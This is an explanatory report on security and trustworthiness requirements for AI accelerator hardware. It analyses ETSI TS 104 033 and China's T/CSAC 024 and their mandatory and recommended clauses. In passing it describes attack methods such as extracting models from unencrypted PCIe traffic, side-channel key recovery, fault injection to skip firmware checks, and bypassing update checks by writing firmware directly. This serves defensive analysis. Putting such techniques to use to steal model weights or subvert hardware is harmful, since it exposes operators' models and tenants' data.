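# Trustworthiness requirements for AI computing hardware and how they are verified

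## AI computing devices and what it means to trust them

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and neural-network processing units (NPUs). A data-centre server typically holds several. Software depends on this hardware, so a password or an encrypted file gives little protection if the chip leaks the data it processes, runs start-up code that somebody has altered, or returns wrong results. Standards bodies in Europe and China have recently published requirements that such hardware must meet to be trustworthy. Understanding these requirements takes some knowledge of how an AI server fits together, a few terms from cryptography, and a clear idea of what it means to trust a machine.

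### The parts of an AI server

*Overview of machine learning computing devices* (ISO/IEC TR 17903, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an AI computing device as one that can specifically accelerate some or all of the work of building and running AI models. A device can consist of other devices working together, so the definition covers both a single accelerator and a whole server with its memory, disks and internal connections. A statement about "the device" may therefore be true of a chip but not of the server that contains it.

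The European standards institute ETSI uses the broader term "AI computing platform". Its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the hardware, the operating system and drivers that control it, and the AI software frameworks on top.

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current AI server, has eight accelerators and two host processors, which are general-purpose chips that run the operating system, load the model and send work to the accelerators. According to NVIDIA, each accelerator has 288 GB of memory, about 2.3 TB in total, and the host processors use a separate system memory of 2 to 4 TB. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally pass through system memory when the model is loaded, then stay in accelerator memory while it runs.

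PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, connects the host processors to the accelerators. NVLink, which is faster, connects the accelerators to one another so that all eight can work on one model. Network cards connect the server to other machines. In the B300, the cards for the cluster network attach directly to the accelerators, so data can travel between the network and an accelerator without passing through a host processor. Protections that only the host enforces do not cover that route.

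Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device and is stored on it. The host, the accelerators and the network cards each have their own firmware. Much of it runs before the operating system starts, and security tools inside the operating system may miss a change to it. An attacker who alters firmware can insert a program that takes over the machine or steals data. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the study on which the 2026 specification builds, includes this threat.

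The remaining part, the baseboard management controller, is a small separate computer inside the server that administrators use to start, monitor and repair the server remotely. In the B300, it has its own network port and provides a remote keyboard, screen, mouse and storage. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies are running, the server cannot boot and only the controller is available. An intruder who takes over the controller can do much of what a person standing at the server could do.

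Because the host and the accelerator start separately and run separate firmware, a check on one gives no information about the other. In an annex to ETSI's specification, each therefore has its own start-up code, unique key and isolated area for sensitive operations.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) defines trust as the degree to which a user or other interested party has confidence that a system will behave as intended. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that people can trust something whether or not it is trustworthy, and that trusting it without establishing the required trustworthiness adds significantly to risk.

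TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), a page from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, traces the wording to an advisory group that worked on it in 2019. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) keeps the definition and adds that "verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. The committee's fuller standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, was still a draft in October 2026.

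The international definition requires hardware both to behave as claimed and to let others verify that it does, but a chip can do the first without the second. A chip that keeps every secret it holds still falls short of the definition if its maker publishes nothing that would let a customer check. For hardware, it is clearer to use a separate word for each property. Trustworthiness is then the property of behaving as claimed under stated conditions, whether or not anyone believes it. Assurance is the evidence that gives grounds for confidence. A NIST glossary describes assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, so assurance always concerns a particular claim. Evidence can support the claim, count against it, or be too thin to settle it, as is usually the case for a buyer who has seen only a data sheet.

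Claims about hardware also differ in whether they assume an attacker. ISO/IEC defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", and security as the degree to which a system protects data so that each party has only the access it is entitled to. A circuit that ages and begins to multiply numbers wrongly has become unreliable. If another customer reads a model's weights out of memory, security has failed, even though every multiplication was correct. The NIST guide uses a broader notion of security that covers both intentional and unintentional adversity.

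A clean result is weaker evidence in a security test than in an endurance test. A laboratory can run many chips for a long time, count the random faults and estimate how often they will occur in service. An adversary, however, will look for the one case that nobody tested. According to NIST, an observation can reveal that a system is insecure, but no observation allows anyone to declare an arbitrary system secure.

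ETSI's 2026 specification sets requirements, but the two ISO/IEC technical reports do not, so a product can neither conform to the reports nor fail them. TR 24028 explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, though it notes that typical machine-learning systems run on "common and untrusted off-the-shelf platforms" that can affect whether the systems execute correctly. TR 17903 surveys number formats, memory access, scheduling and similar features, mainly for their effect on performance. It counts reliability as part of a device's efficiency and has no chapter on security.

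### Four terms from cryptography

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from any amount of data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who knows the correct hash of a firmware file can therefore detect any change to it.

An encryption key is a number that controls how a program scrambles data to make it unreadable, or unscrambles it. The scrambled data is useless without the key for unscrambling it.

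Some schemes use a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a value called a digital signature from the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A signature on firmware shows who approved the firmware but is not evidence that it is free of mistakes.

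A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or chip. Checking the signature requires the signer's public key, which may have its own certificate, and so on up a chain. The chain has to end at a key that the checker accepts without further proof. For an accelerator's identity, that key normally belongs to the manufacturer. It is one of the starting assumptions that engineers call roots of trust.

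### Who the adversary might be

ETSI's 2023 framework lists sixteen threats to an AI computing platform, from fire damage to eavesdropping. Sorting adversaries by their position relative to the machine is more useful for judging a guarantee, because that position largely determines what they can access.

- A remote attacker has only a network connection. This attacker can try the login and service interfaces, exploit known vulnerabilities, intercept traffic, or flood the server with requests until it stops responding.
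- Another tenant is a customer who shares the hardware. The attack starts from something legitimate, such as a rented virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one), and moves sideways into what belongs to other customers.
- The data centre's operator runs the software underneath the customer's own. This includes the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, observe that an engineer with access to the hypervisor can ordinarily read a customer's data straight from memory.
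- Someone with physical access can connect to a debugging port, steal a drive or tap the wiring. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, which extracts an entire neural network from unencrypted PCIe traffic.
- The chip's maker or supplier acts before the customer ever sees the product. The same survey lists stolen information and corrupted models among the possible effects of a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture.

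ETSI's table lists sixteen threats, none of which has the maker or supplier as the attacker. ETSI warns that its tables are not exhaustive, but the 2026 specification adopts the analysis without change, so its requirements start from a list that omits this attacker.

A description of an attacker should cover means as well as position, since a curious technician and an intelligence service may both get into the server room but have very different means. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that present hardware protections offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries such as nation-states.

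### A model on eight rented accelerators

Suppose a company has spent heavily on training a model with one trillion weights. It stores each weight in one byte, so the weights take up 1 TB, and anyone who copies them has the model. To answer customers' requests, the company rents eight accelerators in a single server, each with 288 GB of memory, like the B300. The weights do not fit on one accelerator, so the software puts about 125 GB on each and leaves the other 163 GB for working data.

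The company encrypts the file before uploading it, which protects the weights on the network and on disk. But accelerators ordinarily need unencrypted weights to compute, so the software decrypts them, and they stay readable in memory while the service runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of models in GPU memory, explains that a model in service is a better target than one in training because its weights no longer change, so an adversary can combine fragments captured at different times.

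The company controls its own software but not the machine. The cloud provider owns the server, the PCIe connections and the links between the accelerators. Other tenants may share the rack and the network. The next customer to rent the machine may also be able to recover the company's model if the storage was not thoroughly erased, a risk included in ETSI's list of threats to models.

With ordinary servers, the company's main protection against the provider is a contract. It can add technical protection by choosing hardware with confidential computing, in which the processor and accelerators block the hypervisor from accessing the customer's memory and produce signed reports of their own state. Asad and colleagues, whose employer Confidential.ai develops such a system, specify who must be trusted under their design and which attacks it does not cover. Even with such a design, an engineer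 could not simply tell the company that the accelerators were trustworthy, because the answer depends on the claim and the adversary.

| Claim | Adversary or cause | What the design offers | Whom the company still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | Remote attacker | Encrypted connections between checked machines; no help against a bug in the company's own program, or against copying the model's behaviour through repeated queries | Its own programmers |
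| The weights stay secret | Another tenant, or an engineer with hypervisor access | Hardware blocks direct reading of memory; attacks that infer data from timing remain partly open | The chips' makers |
| The weights stay secret | A technician who opens the running server | Nothing; the design assumes that this does not happen | The owner of the data centre |
| The weights stay secret | The chips' makers | Nothing; the design trusts their hardware and firmware | The chips' makers |
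| The service stays available | The operator | Nothing; the operator can shut the machine down | The operator |
| The results are correct | A faulty circuit, with no adversary | No test of the chip's arithmetic | The makers' testing and the operator's maintenance |

The row about the technician contains an awkward assumption. Asad and colleagues trust the owner of the building but distrust the company that runs the hypervisor, and in a cloud these are usually the same company. The distinction is reasonable if the worry is one dishonest engineer, or a hacker using that engineer's account, who works remotely and cannot put a probe on the memory wiring. It is much less reasonable if the provider as a whole wants the weights, or if a government can compel it to hand them over, because the provider can send somebody to the machine. Asad and colleagues cite three recent attacks, BadRAM from 2024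 and Battering RAM and TEE.Fail from 2025, as demonstrations that current designs are vulnerable to people with physical access to running hardware.

The company can buy the server and keep it in its own locked room, which reduces its reliance on the data centre's owner but not on the chips' makers. It checks that its accelerators are genuine using signed reports. These reports depend on certificates that lead back to the manufacturer's key, so they cannot resolve doubts about the manufacturer itself.

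## What the European specification requires of an AI computing platform

A buyer who cannot inspect a server's chips can ask whether the server meets a published standard. The closest fit in Europe is TS 104 033, a technical specification for designers of AI computing platforms that ETSI published in May 2026. It covers platforms in data centres and at edge sites, which are smaller installations near the source of the data, such as a factory.

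In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a product can conform without meeting any of the recommendations. Only the parts labelled normative count towards conformity, and the parts labelled informative are explanatory.

The specification divides a platform into three layers. The hardware layer has the processors, accelerators, storage and network cards. The basic software layer has the operating system, the chip makers' development kits and the software that creates virtual machines. The application enabling layer sits above them and has the frameworks developers use to build models, along with management tools. Clause 5 sets the requirements for all three layers together. It has six groups of baseline requirements that protect the platform itself, followed by seven services that customers use to protect their models and data.

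### The threats behind the requirements

The requirements are based on the threat analysis in ETSI's 2023 study. Besides the sixteen threats to the platform, the study lists 21 threats to the assets on it: eight to models, six to training data, five to the scripts that control training, and one each to test data and the data that users send to a running model. It classes nine of the sixteen platform threats, including altered firmware, as indirect, meaning that the attack does not itself harm a model or dataset but puts the attacker in a position to do so. Much of the work of protecting a model is therefore ordinary server security.

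The study's scope excludes physical destruction and any adversary who gains complete control of the platform through physical methods or by manipulating people. Such an adversary is close to a cloud provider that turns against its customer. The 2026 specification does not repeat the exclusion of this adversary, but its only mandatory clauses against an attacker with physical access to the machine are its rules on physical ports.

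The 2026 specification also omits the study's group of system hardening measures, which included fixing every known high-risk vulnerability and separating the management network from the one that carries customers' data. The study matched each group of baseline measures to the threats it reduces, and hardening was the only group matched to an attacker who exploits known vulnerabilities. For this threat, the specification relies mainly on software update rules that ETSI took from a standard for consumer devices.

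### Baseline requirements for the platform itself

The access control requirements have the strictest wording. External physical interfaces "shall be disabled" after manufacture. The specification gives the example of JTAG, a port engineers use to read and control a chip's internals during testing. The platform must also block remote access to root accounts, whose users can do anything on the machine, and admit only parties it has identified, authenticated and authorised.

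The 2023 study let designers choose between disabling a port and restricting who could use it. The specification requires both, although restricting access makes little sense for a port that no longer works. It also does not define disabling. A maker can blow a fuse inside the chip, which is permanent, or switch the port off in software, which an attacker who controls the firmware may be able to undo. A buyer would have to ask which method the maker used. *MID-057*, a page of advice from the US research organisation MITRE, favours fuses and says that removing the connector from the circuit board is not enough. It allows a port that an authenticated administrator can switch back on for diagnosis. The corresponding rule for consumer devices, as quoted by the testing company Kiwa, requires only disabling in software.

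For integrity, the platform "shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism". With secure boot, a device runs each piece of start-up code only after it passes a check. The clause does not specify which devices need secure boot, so a designer could argue that checking only the host's firmware is enough.

Clause 5 mentions remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed report of what code it has loaded, only in an example of how to satisfy the secure boot rule. A platform can therefore conform even if it cannot prove to the customer who rents it that it checked its own start-up. The specification recommends but does not require checking a model for changes before running it.

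The platform must protect data travelling to and from it, and must exchange data only with authorised parties. The baseline clause on stored data requires only that the platform can back up and restore its configuration and other data needed for recovery. Audit logs must include events that concern AI assets, and the platform must restrict who can read the logs. The specification recommends, but does not require, protecting log records from later alteration. All the clauses on responding to attacks, such as those on detecting intrusions and abnormal traffic, are also recommendations, as are those on monitoring accelerators' health.

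### Services for the platform's users

The seven services vary in strength in two ways. A service can itself be mandatory or recommended, and so can each of its features.

| Service | Status | Mandatory features | Recommended features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and data in transit and storage | Shall | Confidentiality; no tenant can reach another's content | Separate keys managed by each tenant; hardware-bound decryption; integrity checks before use |
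| Protecting them during processing | Shall | Isolated environments | Protection of the link between host and accelerator; resistance to flooding with requests; detection of unusual model activity |
| Isolating accelerator resources | Shall | Each tenant's share is exclusive and capped; separated traffic for remote access | Isolation by hardware instead of software; separation of prompts, data and reasoning |
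| Recovering interrupted training | Shall | Detection of faults; resumption of training | None |
| Detecting attacks on running models | Should | None | Checks on outputs; support for any model; low overhead; coverage of several attacks |
| Protecting AI logs | Shall | Acceptance of logs from customers; limits on access, including administrators' | Protection against or detection of changes; alerts; backup; transfer to a third party |
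| Model bill of materials | Should | If the platform offers it: an interface, keys that the platform protects, and a signed or hashed record | Hardware protection for the keys |

The specification recommends, but does not require, several features that the company with eight rented accelerators would most want. One is protection of the link between host and accelerator, by encryption, isolation or both. A conforming server can therefore send model weights across PCIe unencrypted, which the Hermes attack exploits. Tenant isolation is mandatory, but a designer may implement it in software, where a bug could expose one customer's data to another.

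Hardware-bound decryption ties a model to one accelerator. In the procedure that ETSI described in 2023, the administrator sends the model's decryption key to the chosen accelerator, which encrypts it with a secret that only that chip holds. A thief who copies the encrypted model or steals the drive cannot recover the key on another machine. When an application loads the model, the accelerator's protected area decrypts the key and passes it to software running beside the application, and that software decrypts the model. The binding therefore does not stop an intruder who can read the host's memory while the model loads.

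Clause 5 also does not require a platform to erase storage before reassigning it to another tenant, although ETSI lists incomplete erasure as a threat. The general rule that no tenant may access another's content covers this case in principle, but it specifies no erasure method for designers or testers to check.

The specification's provisions on attack detection are all recommendations. In attack detection, a second model examines the queries sent to the first. According to the 2023 study, an application can hold each query until the detector has cleared it, which stops more attacks but delays every answer. It can instead run the detector in parallel and use the result only to block later queries or raise an alert, which is faster but lets the first malicious query through.

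### How log protection works

AI logs record events such as a change to a model's parameters, the choice of training data or the deletion of a model file. Investigators rely on these logs after an incident, so an intruder has good reason to alter them.

ETSI's 2023 study describes a procedure for detecting such changes, and the 2026 specification refers designers to it. An application sends its log files to a log protection module, which converts them to a common format, stores them, and computes a verification value from them. The module keeps this value as a baseline. When an auditor asks for the logs, the module recomputes the value from the stored files and compares it with the baseline.

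For large sets of logs, the study suggests a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. With four log files L1 to L4 and a hash function H, the module computes:

- one hash per file: h1 = H(L1), h2 = H(L2), h3 = H(L3), h4 = H(L4)
- one hash per pair: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- the root: H(h12, h34)

Changing one character in L3 changes h3, then h34, then the root. Swapping L1 and L2 changes h12 and therefore the root, so this one short value can be used to check both the content of the files and their order. If the root does not match, the auditor can find the altered file by comparing the new hashes with the stored ones from the top down, following the branch that differs. With a million files, this search goes through about twenty levels.

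The method works only if the root is protected, because an administrator who can rewrite both a log file and the stored root can make the check succeed on false records. The study suggests keeping the root in a security chip, on a trusted remote server or in a blockchain, but treats the choice as outside its scope. For a customer who distrusts the platform's operator, the strongest of these arrangements would be to copy the root regularly to a party the operator does not control. The 2026 specification recommends that the service be able to transfer logs to a trusted third party, though mainly for platforms short of storage.

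Hashes also cannot recover an event that never reached the module. If an intruder controls the application before it sends its log, the module will protect whatever the intruder sends.

The mandatory part of the service is weaker than its name suggests. A platform must accept logs and restrict access to them, including access by administrators, but the specification only recommends preventing or detecting tampering. A note adds that the service "should be a requirement" in data centres. Since the clause is already mandatory, it is unclear whether the note means to exempt edge sites.

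### The model bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that users can check whether a flaw discovered in one component affects them. A model bill of materials does the same for an AI model. ETSI suggests in an annex that it record the training and test data, any earlier model from which training started, the model's structure, and properties such as its accuracy. The annex takes its general design from CycloneDX, an existing format for such lists.

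The platform's part is to make the record hard to falsify afterwards:

1. During training, the application sends information to the platform's bill-of-materials module, for example the identity of a dataset or of the server on which training took place.
2. The module passes the information to an integrity protection module, which computes a hash or a digital signature.
3. The first module builds a "proof manifest" from the result and returns it to the application.
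4. An investigator who later examines the model can use the manifest to check that nobody has changed the record since.

The manifest shows only that a record is unchanged and that a holder of the platform's key vouched for it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset that contains poisoned examples, planted to corrupt the model's behaviour. Reliable records would let anyone holding the model check whether that dataset was used to train it. But if the developer recorded the wrong dataset, the platform will still produce a valid proof for the false record. To prevent this, the platform would have to observe the training data itself, which the specification does not require.

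The specification requires the platform to provide and protect the key that authenticates the statement, but only recommends protecting it in hardware. When the developer owns the platform, the same company makes the statement and holds the key, so an outside investigator gains little from the authentication unless hardware prevents the company from accessing the key.

According to the annex, detailed records of this kind help attackers choose their methods and make attacks easier. ETSI therefore advises dividing the entries into public ones and private ones under strict access control, and listing only what suits the application. It leaves the format of the manifest out of scope and says the format needs research and standardisation before model bills of materials can be widely used. Until then, one maker's platform may be unable to interpret a proof from another's.

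### Optional hardware and untestable connections

According to its scope statement, the specification defines "the components to be implemented in the platform and their interfaces". These components, which include the hardware root of trust, the unique key in each chip and the isolated execution areas, distinguish a platform with strong hardware protection from one that relies on software. They appear in Annex B, which is informative and therefore sets no requirements.

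The change history shows that ETSI moved the clause that became Annex B out of the main body in January 2026, then replaced "shall" with "should" throughout it in March, turning its requirements into recommendations. Annex B also defines fifteen reference points, the connections over which components exchange keys, measurements and alerts. According to a note, these are advisory and "not directly visible and not testable". Vendors may merge components, so some of these connections need not exist separately.

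ETSI's announcement of the specification describes the requirements as mandatory and the components as recommended (ETSI, 2026). There is a reasonable case for this division. Accelerator makers build their security functions in different ways, and edge devices have less room and power than data-centre servers. A standard that prescribed one arrangement of components would exclude sound designs and soon be out of date. If a requirement instead describes an outcome, such as "no other tenant can use this tenant's memory", designers can choose how to meet it, and testers can try to violate it without knowing the internal layout. Makers are also more likely to adopt a specification that existing products can meet.

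On a literal reading, two servers with very different protections could both conform to TS 104 033. One might separate tenants with driver software, check only the host's start-up code, send weights over PCIe unencrypted and offer no attestation. The other might partition its accelerators in hardware, encrypt the PCIe link and give each chip a key for signing reports of its state. Only the second would give the company with the trillion-weight model any technical protection from its cloud provider. A careful buyer would therefore have to pick out the recommended clauses that matter and make them requirements in the contract.

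Outcome-based rules also need precise wording, and the specification's wording is uneven. It recommends making it "difficult" for a tenant to infer that other tenants exist, but does not define how difficult or against what kind of attacker. The core rules on accelerator isolation appear in a paragraph labelled as an example, and examples in a standard normally illustrate requirements without creating any. This is probably an editing slip, since the 2023 study states the same rules in ordinary text. Annexes C and D describe in detail how to set up a confidential computing environment and produce a bill-of-materials proof, but for almost every other mechanism they only refer back to the study.

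### Two borrowed baselines

For general security hygiene, the platform specification reuses an ETSI standard for household products, *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), known as EN 303 645. That standard covers devices such as children's toys, baby monitors, door locks and smart televisions. Annex A of the platform specification copies the standard's checklist and marks each provision as mandatory, recommended or conditional.

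This choice makes some sense because servers also suffer from shared default passwords, missing updates and unnecessary open interfaces, and a baseboard management controller is, in effect, a small networked device inside a larger one. The standard is also well known. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australian rules in force since March 2026 base mandatory requirements for smart devices on it. In Germany, manufacturers can apply it voluntarily, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from the federal information security office (BSI). Test houses have a companion document for the standard, TS 103 701, which Kiwa uses for its assessments, but the platform specification has no equivalent.

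But ETSI did little to adapt the checklist to a data centre. It still includes conditions about consumers' consent and provisions on easy installation. According to its introduction, Annex A will identify the requirements that cannot apply directly to computing platforms, but the checklist does not mark them. A summary table near the start of the specification has "n/a" beside the ban on universal default passwords, yet Annex A makes it mandatory wherever users or machines log in with passwords. The "n/a" may mean only that ETSI added nothing to the original rule, but a manufacturer that ships every management controller with the same password could cite it in its defence.

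The specification is also inconsistent about the checklist's legal status. Annex A is normative, and under the main text the consumer baseline applies. But the reference list puts EN 303 645 among the informative documents, which are "not required for conformance". The annex gives only the numbers of the provisions, so nobody can apply it without EN 303 645.

The second baseline fits the subject better. ETSI (2025) issued EN 304 223 as a European Standard, with security requirements for the organisations that develop and operate AI systems. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it, a status that a technical specification such as TS 104 033 does not have. Annex F maps its provisions to the platform's clauses, and the mapping shows several gaps in strength:

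- EN 304 223 obliges developers and operators to build systems that withstand attacks on the model, unexpected inputs and failures. Of the four sets of platform clauses mapped to this duty, only training recovery is mandatory.
- They shall also keep an inventory of their assets. The matching platform service is the model bill of materials, which is optional.
- Developers shall publish hashes of the model components that they share, so that others can verify them. The platform's check of a model before it runs, which could use those hashes, is a recommendation.

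These gaps are not contradictions, because the duties in EN 304 223 fall on organisations, which can meet them with their own tools on any server. But an operator cannot assume that a conforming platform will supply what EN 304 223 requires the operator to have. Annex F makes it less clear who holds these duties, because it assigns the platform itself the role of "system operator", which EN 304 223 defines as a business or other organisation.

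### Who checks conformity

As of December 2026, there appears to be no certification scheme for TS 104 033 and no published revision of it. EN 304 223, which covers AI systems rather than the platforms beneath them, has its own assessment document, TS 104 216. That document was still in development when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported on the standard around the turn of the year. The British Standards Institution launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes as covering biometric systems, language-model applications and risk management.

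Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, offers a general method that an assessor could adapt. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains that organisations first turn their requirements into measurable thresholds, then collect evidence automatically and repeat the assessment on a schedule or after a change. The assessment can be internal or involve an outside auditor. Repeated checks would suit an AI platform's firmware, which changes with every update. However, someone would first have to decide what to measure, and vague clauses, such as the one on hiding tenants from one another, give little guidance.

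Public discussion of the specification has so far included little scrutiny. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists hardware-bound decryption and tenant-specific keys alongside mandatory protections without saying that they are only recommended. CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms* also summarises the document. A purchasing department that relied on such summaries could easily assume that every compliant server has these features.

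ETSI presents the specification as supporting compliance with regulation, including the EU's AI Act, but the document's legal notice, which is standard wording, contains no claim that it conforms to any law. For now, only the maker vouches for a statement of conformity with the specification, so a customer who wants more assurance has to ask for evidence on each clause.

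## What the Chinese specifications require of an AI accelerator chip

ETSI's specification covers a whole platform and often does not specify which of the platform's chips a clause applies to. The Cybersecurity Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范, 2025) covers only the accelerator. The association published it as T/CSAC 024—2025 on 28 November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. It applies to GPUs, NPUs and similar chips in data centres, but not to those at edge sites, which ETSI's specification also covers.

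The specification has 19 requirements under seven headings. Eleven are mandatory, marked by the word 应 ("shall"), and eight are recommendations, marked by 宜 ("should"). Only the mandatory requirements count towards conformity, but each of the 19 has its own test method, and makers can choose to be tested on the recommended ones.

| Heading | Clause | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.1 a | The chip has a unique identifier | Mandatory |
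| | 5.1 b | The chip has an identity certificate generated from a hardware root of trust | Recommended |
| | 5.1 c | Using the root key does not leak secrets through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions | Recommended |
| | 5.1 d | Disturbing the voltage, frequency or temperature during the start-up check does not give an attacker control | Recommended |
| Interfaces | 5.2 a | Debugging interfaces can be closed | Mandatory |
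| | 5.2 b | No external interface bypasses the chip's protections to reach its internal storage | Mandatory |
| | 5.2 c | Debugging and serial interfaces require authentication, and the chip protects the credentials | Mandatory |
| Firmware | 5.3 a | The firmware has no high-severity vulnerability made public more than six months ago, and the maker has a process for handling new ones | Mandatory |
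| | 5.3 b | The chip can back up and recover its firmware | Mandatory |
| | 5.3 c | The chip checks the integrity and origin of each update and stops if the check fails | Mandatory |
| | 5.3 d | The chip refuses to return to an older firmware version | Mandatory |
| | 5.3 e | The chip checks its firmware at power-on, and stops or raises an alarm if the check fails | Recommended |
| | 5.3 f | Access control protects the start-up firmware while the chip runs | Recommended |
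| Secure storage | 5.4 | The chip has protected storage for keys and other sensitive parameters | Mandatory |
| Cryptography | 5.5 | The chip's cryptographic functions meet at least security level 1 of GM/T 0008—2012 | Mandatory |
| Fault detection | 5.6 | The chip detects power loss, broken links and damaged firmware, and logs them or raises an alarm | Mandatory |
| Data protection | 5.7 a | The chip has a preset root key protected by hardware | Recommended |
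| | 5.7 b | Keys derived from the root key can encrypt models and datasets | Recommended |
| | 5.7 c | A hardware trusted execution environment protects models, data and keys in the accelerator's memory | Recommended |

### What a conforming chip must have

A maker may ship a chip with its debugging port open if the chip has a way to close it. While the port is open, anyone using it must authenticate. The specification does not state who must close the port or whether closing it must be permanent, so a buyer who wants the port closed on delivery has to put that in the contract.

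The update and rollback clauses protect against different attacks. Suppose version 5 of a chip's firmware fixes a flaw in version 4. If an attacker sends the chip an altered copy of version 5, the check on integrity and origin will reject it. This check normally uses a digital signature, although the specification accepts other effective methods. An unaltered copy of version 4 would pass the same check, because the maker signed it too. Installing it would bring back the flaw, so the chip must also refuse any version older than the one it has.

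Under the vulnerability clause, firmware fails if it contains a high-severity flaw that has been listed for more than six months in a recognised database, such as the international CVE list or its Chinese counterparts. Firmware can therefore pass with a serious flaw that has been public for up to six months, and a chip that passes in June can fail in December with the same firmware.

GM/T 0008—2012, named in the cryptography clause, is a Chinese standard for testing the cryptography in security chips. Level 1 is its lowest level. To pass, a maker must show a certificate from the testing centre of China's State Cryptography Administration, so a foreign certificate would not be enough.

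The fault clause covers failures that interrupt work. A chip that multiplies numbers wrongly and raises no error can still conform.

### What a conforming chip may lack

Most of the recommendations depend on either a root key or a firmware check at start-up. The root key, known elsewhere as a hardware unique key, is a secret unique to each chip and set at manufacture. A maker can leave out both the root key and the start-up check and still meet all eleven mandatory requirements. Even the update check does not need a secret in the chip, because checking a signature takes only the maker's public key.

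The update rules offer weaker protection because the start-up check is not required. An attacker who has physical access or exploits a flaw in privileged software may be able to write directly to the memory that stores the firmware. This bypasses the official update route, so the update check never runs, and the chip runs the altered code when it next starts. Access control over the start-up firmware would make this harder, but it is also only recommended. Even the recommended start-up check allows a chip to raise an alarm and continue, although the matching test requires that altered firmware prevent a normal start.

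The mandatory identifier also does not prove a chip's identity, because it is a number that the chip reports, and an impostor can report the same number. A chip with an identity certificate and the matching private key can instead sign a new random message for each challenge, which an impostor without the key cannot do.

The Chinese specifications require a chip to have protected storage for keys, but not a root key. A root key lets the chip support hardware-bound decryption, which ETSI also recommends. A chip without one leaves the factory with no secret of its own, though its storage can still protect keys that the customer loads later.

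Two of the recommendations concern attacks with laboratory equipment:

- In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures something that the chip gives off while it works. Power use, for example, varies slightly with the data being processed. By recording it over many decryptions and comparing the records with predictions for each possible value of a small part of the key, an attacker can recover the key piece by piece. The recommendation covers only operations that use the root key, so it does not address leaks about a model while the chip runs it.
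- In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen moment. A brief drop in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects altered firmware.

The specification does not require a trusted execution environment, which is the most important omission for the company that rents eight accelerators. Without one, the provider's software can read the weights in accelerator memory through the ordinary driver. The ban on interfaces that bypass the chip's protections does not prevent this, because the chip has no protection against its host for the driver to bypass. The specification also does not require a chip to separate tenants who share it or to report which firmware it has loaded.

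A trusted execution environment is recommended rather than required, but a maker that chooses to provide one faces a demanding test. The test includes attempts to read memory with physical probes, an attack that the Confidential.ai design excludes.

### Who wrote the specification and who gains from it

The preface of T/CSAC 024 lists 23 drafting organisations, starting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body. Five of them design AI chips: Huawei, Enflame, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. The list includes no foreign chip makers. Other drafters, including Alibaba Cloud, China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Unicom, buy or operate AI chips.

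Huawei also leads the group on chips and systems in China's national AI standards subcommittee, and the institute is one of the group's two deputy leaders, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Chip and System Research Working Group*, a page from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

The specification gives no reasons for its choice of mandatory clauses, so they can only be inferred from how hard each clause is to meet. A maker can often add an update check or a process for handling vulnerabilities to a chip already on sale, because these are mostly matters of firmware and organisation. Installing a root key requires a secure step in the factory, and a trusted execution environment usually requires circuits that can only be added in a new generation of the chip. Leaving these two out of the mandatory list lets makers declare conformity for existing products. A maker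 with stronger protections loses some of its advantage, but can still demonstrate those protections through the voluntary tests.

Buyers get more conforming suppliers to choose from and ready-made tests to write into contracts, but they learn less from the claim "conforms to T/CSAC 024". Cloud operators have another reason to accept a low minimum. A trusted execution environment protects tenants against the operator, so an operator has little reason to pay for one unless customers demand it.

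Some drafters had reasons to want stronger protections. SenseTime and iFlytek develop models whose weights they need to protect, and another drafter, an Ant Group company, sells secure computing services. The result could be a compromise that gave these companies agreed wording and tests for the stronger protections but didn't require chips to provide them.

### The national guide and the platform framework

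T/CSAC 024 is a group standard, which means that a Chinese association published it for voluntary use. About six weeks later, on 12 January 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI accelerator chips. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, reports that the guide has the same seven headings as T/CSAC 024 and also includes test methods. The guide sorts its requirements into basic and enhanced levels.

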